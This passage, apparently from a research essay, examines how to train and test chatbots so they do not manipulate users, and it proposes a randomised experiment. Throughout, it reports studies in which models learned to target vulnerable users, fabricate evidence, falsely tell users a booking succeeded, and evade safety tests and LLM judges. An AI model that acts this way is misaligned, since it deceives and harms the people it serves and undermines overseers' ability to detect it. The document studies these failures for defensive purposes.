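Harmful behaviour also doesn't prove that a model has a corresponding objective. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) reports experiments in which a model playing a profit-maximising character continued to conceal more information even when this worked against the character's stated goal. Likewise, if a chatbot flatters users after path-specific training, the flattery may be left over from earlier training. A chatbot that doesn't flatter after ordinary training may not have learned that flattery increases its reward.

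The experiment therefore tests the practical result of the training, which depends on the objective, the starting model and the stability of the protected state together. That result may be all that matters to a user. But a bad result would not refute the theorem, and the incentive could remain even after a good result.

### Harm that an average can hide

The second premise raises the measurement and confounding problems discussed in earlier sections. Removing compliments from randomly chosen conversations avoids many of them, but doesn't measure the effect of feeling flattered. Measuring that feeling in every turn would interrupt the user. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) warns that repeated questions can change behaviour and may encourage people to keep their answers stable.

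A model may also manipulate only a few people. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained models on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a harmful temptation, such as taking drugs, and some rated it more highly if it encouraged them to give in. Even when only 2 per cent of users were vulnerable to this, the model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

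If a stove chatbot used flattery to move 2 per cent of people by 50 points and nobody else, the average effect would be 1 point. An experiment designed to detect 2 points would probably miss it. In a group of 3,136 people, about 63 would be vulnerable, and a 50-point effect would be obvious among them if the researchers knew who they were. The researchers would therefore have to measure traits such as dependence on chatbots before the conversation, or deliberately recruit vulnerable people, with safeguards against harming them.

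Standard safety tests may not detect manipulation. Williams and colleagues found that their manipulative models often scored no worse than the original model on existing tests of sycophancy and toxicity.

### New models and new routes

The third premise is the weakest, because training changes the model that the earlier estimates describe. Suppose the ordinary stove chatbot shifts belief by 3 points through flattery and 7 through everything else, and that after path-specific training the figures are 0 and 10. The chatbot may have become better at explaining, or it may have started to invent deadlines for replacing stoves. Nobody measured false urgency, so its effect would be part of the direct effect, which the objective rewards.

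This kind of substitution happens in practice. Williams and colleagues used language models as judges to filter manipulative conversations out of the training data. This helped in some settings, but in others the model being trained learned subtler manipulation. In their experiments, a booking assistant whose software kept failing also learned two different ways to get the same reward. It told users that their booking had succeeded, and it made them doubt whether they should travel at all.

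Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model on a path-specific objective protecting users' beliefs or feelings. Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) came closest in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, where they trained two small models to play the prosecutor in games based on historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Another language model played the juror and stated its probability of convicting after each of three messages. Each game had a fixed list of evidence, so the researchers could treat factual claims the list didn't support as fabrications.

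When the reward depended on the change in the juror's belief, both models learned to fabricate. Against a juror whose belief started at 10 per cent, fabrications rose from about one per game to more than six. The smaller model's average effect on the juror rose from 49 to 86 percentage points.

Wei and colleagues then changed the reward. With belief measured from 0 to 1, and leaving out a small bonus for correct formatting, it was:

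Reward = change in belief − 0.3 × number of forbidden strategies used

The list had eleven forbidden strategies, including false information, threats and impersonating an authority. After training with the penalty, the models used about 55 per cent fewer of them per game. The models' effect on the juror grew by about a quarter, far less than without the penalty. Coercive strategies fell more than distortive ones, such as fabrication and misrepresentation. When the researchers first trained the models on clean examples from a stronger model, forbidden strategies fell by 72 and 61 per cent, and persuasion improved by 31 and 49 per cent.

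Under this penalty, the model can still gain from fabricating. If a fabrication raises the juror's belief by 0.4, the model gains 0.1 after the penalty of 0.3. A second fabrication in the same game adds no further penalty, because the penalty depends on whether a strategy appears, not how often. By contrast, a path-specific reward that protected the juror from false claims would give the model no reward for the 0.4 increase, however many fabrications produced it.

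The measurement is also not fully independent, because the same language model played the juror, imposed the penalties and made the final count of forbidden strategies. Some of the apparent improvement could therefore come from tactics that this model fails to recognise. Flattery isn't on the list of forbidden strategies, so a prosecutor that switched from threatening the juror to flattering it would appear to have improved.

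Wei and colleagues also trained models to recognise fabrications. The models became almost perfectly accurate at this, but they still used forbidden strategies about as often as before. A developer therefore can't treat a model's ability to identify a forbidden route as evidence that the model will avoid it.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies a related causal idea to reward models, which predict how people will rate a response. Its method is designed to keep irrelevant features, such as length, from influencing the prediction. This protects the training signal from biased ratings, but it doesn't prevent the chatbot from influencing a user's feelings or beliefs.

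Old estimates may be wrong for a new model even when it uses the same tactics equally often. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) reports that one kind of fine-tuning raised the success rate of a model's lies from 41 per cent to 76 or 77 per cent, without a clear change in how often it lied. The increase was almost the same when the training was meant to favour honesty. A developer who multiplied the number of lies the new model told by the old effect of each lie would badly underestimate the harm.

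Results may not carry over between subjects either. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) argues that testing one dimension in one setting can't adequately describe how models manipulate. It also found that telling a model how it would be graded had little effect on its behaviour unless the grade was built into the structure of the task. Describing a path-specific objective in a prompt would therefore be a poor substitute for training a model on it.

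### A two-by-two test

Since old estimates can't be trusted for a new model, researchers have to test the new model itself. They can do so by crossing two factors: whether a person talks to the ordinary or the path-specific model, and whether an editor removes the forbidden component from its replies. For flattery, the experiment would go as follows:

1. Train both models from the same starting point, with the same data and amount of training, so that only the reward differs.
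2. Randomly assign each person to one of the two models, with or without the removal of compliments. The editor leaves as much praise as the neutral chatbot gives, because that is the default in the objective. In the other two groups, it rephrases replies without removing anything.
3. Measure belief before the conversation, straight after it and a month later.
4. Have coders who don't know which model wrote the messages check them for false claims, pressure and other tactics that the objective doesn't cover.

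Before collecting data, the researchers publish the comparisons they will make. The main one is:

(ordinary, compliments allowed − ordinary, removed) − (path-specific, compliments allowed − path-specific, removed)

This comparison estimates how much less the path-specific model relies on excess compliments, but it isn't enough by itself to validate the objective. All three path-specific models in the table have the same result, 2.5 points.

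| Model | Compliments allowed | Excess compliments removed | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10.0 | 7.0 | 3.0 |
| Path-specific, as intended | 7.5 | 7.0 | 0.5 |
| Path-specific, with a new route | 10.0 | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Path-specific, with worse explanations | 4.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 |

The researchers therefore also have to compare the two models after editing. A rise from 7.0 to 9.5 could come from better explanations or a new form of manipulation, and the researchers could use the coders' results to help determine which. A fall to 4.0 would mean the objective had made the chatbot less informative.

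Under a reasonable rule, validation would fail in any of three cases. First, the 95 per cent interval for the main comparison includes zero. Second, the interval for the path-specific model's own loss extends above 2 points. Third, the edited path-specific model is more persuasive than the edited ordinary one and the coders find more false claims or pressure in its messages. An imprecise result counts as a failure, so a developer can't pass by running a study too small to find anything.

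This test needs a lot of people. Suppose changes in belief have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the researchers want an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 2-point effect at the usual 5 per cent significance level. For a simple difference between two groups, the number in each group is:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 2² = 1,568

The main comparison involves four averages instead of two, which doubles the variance:

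n = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 2² = 3,136

The whole experiment therefore needs 12,544 people. With groups of that size, the path-specific model's own loss has a margin of error of about 1 point. If its true loss were half a point, the interval would stay below the 2-point limit about 84 per cent of the time.

The follow-up would need even more people. If the 2-point difference faded as much in a month as GPT-4o's persuasive effect did in the study by Hackenburg and colleagues, about 0.8 points would remain. Detecting that would take 19,600 people per group, or 78,400 in total, before allowing for dropout. A follow-up with the original 12,544 people could reliably detect a difference only if it had been at least about 5 points at first. It could still show whether the path-specific model's influence lasts much longer than the ordinary model's.

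Adding participants doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. Carey and colleagues distinguish between auditing a model and auditing a training procedure, and an experiment with one ordinary model and one path-specific model audits only the models. If the loss from removing compliments varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the difference between one ordinary and one path-specific run would have a standard deviation of about 2.8 points from chance in training alone. With eight runs of each kind, the standard deviation of the difference between their averages would fall to 1 point. A developer who wants to recommend the objective to others therefore needs several runs, but one who only wants to release a particular chatbot can test that chatbot.

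### Simulated users

Using language models to play the users would make all this much cheaper. Researchers can also copy a simulated user, let one copy talk to the neutral chatbot and record how flattered it reports feeling, then try to produce the same feeling in the copy that talks to the arguing chatbot. The second copy's belief would be the cross-world outcome, Y(1, M(0)), which no experiment on people can observe.

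Yang and Yeung used much the same procedure on a model's answers. They removed the pressure from a prompt but kept the evidence, recorded part of the model's internal activity as it processed this version, and imposed that activity on the model as it answered the original prompt. In their main test, the model then resisted pressure and responded to evidence essentially every time. The method requires a version of the prompt without the pressure, which is harder to write when one sentence contains both pressure and evidence.

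Even a precise answer would describe the simulated user. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 British participants. Each participant rated a position on each of three topics, including universal basic income, then read three Reddit comments on the topic and rated the position again. The researchers gave the models each participant's answers about demographics and personality and asked them to predict the new rating.

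When the models were also given the person's real first rating, five of the six showed no clear bias in either direction. But their predictions were off by an average of 0.64 to 0.90 steps on a five-step scale. The simulated opinions changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts. When the models had to generate the first rating too, they failed to produce realistic changes.

The models' failure to predict which comments people would find convincing matters more for testing a path-specific objective, because simulated users could show the right average change in belief while responding to the wrong parts of a message. Mediation analysis also depends on the relationships between variables. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement* (2026) cites studies in which simulated averages resembled human ones, but these relationships, the variation and the differences between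 subgroups did not.

Other studies give similar warnings. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans* (2026) notes that earlier comparisons mostly tested whether models reproduce people's fixed opinions, not their responses to a particular argument. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability* reports that ordinary language models can respond too strongly to naive persuasion. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that a simulator can match how customers talk and still get their decisions wrong.

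The Old Bailey games may be an example. False information, misrepresentation and coercive demands were among the strategies most strongly associated with changes in the simulated juror's beliefs. The trained prosecutor's coercive lines included "I urge you to update your belief", which a language model might follow as an instruction and a human juror might find odd. Hackenburg and colleagues, who studied people, found no such advantage for inaccurate claims. The subjects were very different, but a model trained against a simulated juror could learn to fabricate because of a weakness that people don't share. It could also fail to learn a kind of flattery that works only on people.

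Simulated users are still useful for finding failures. If a path-specific chatbot flatters or lies to them, the transcripts are evidence of how it behaves, even if the users' beliefs are unrealistic. A chatbot that passes should go on to the experiment with people.

Researchers could also test the simulator on an experiment that removed one ingredient of the conversation and whose result they already know. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reviews how researchers have validated simulations, for example by comparing average effects or checking whether effects have the right sign. For this purpose, a simulator should also reproduce how much of the effect is lost when an ingredient is removed. In the Canadian and Polish election experiments, banning the chatbots from using facts removed more than half of their effect. If the same ban removed only 10 per cent of the effect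 in a simulator, that simulator would be unsuitable for testing the information path. A simulator that matches the results from both countries would deserve more trust, provided that its training data didn't include the published results.
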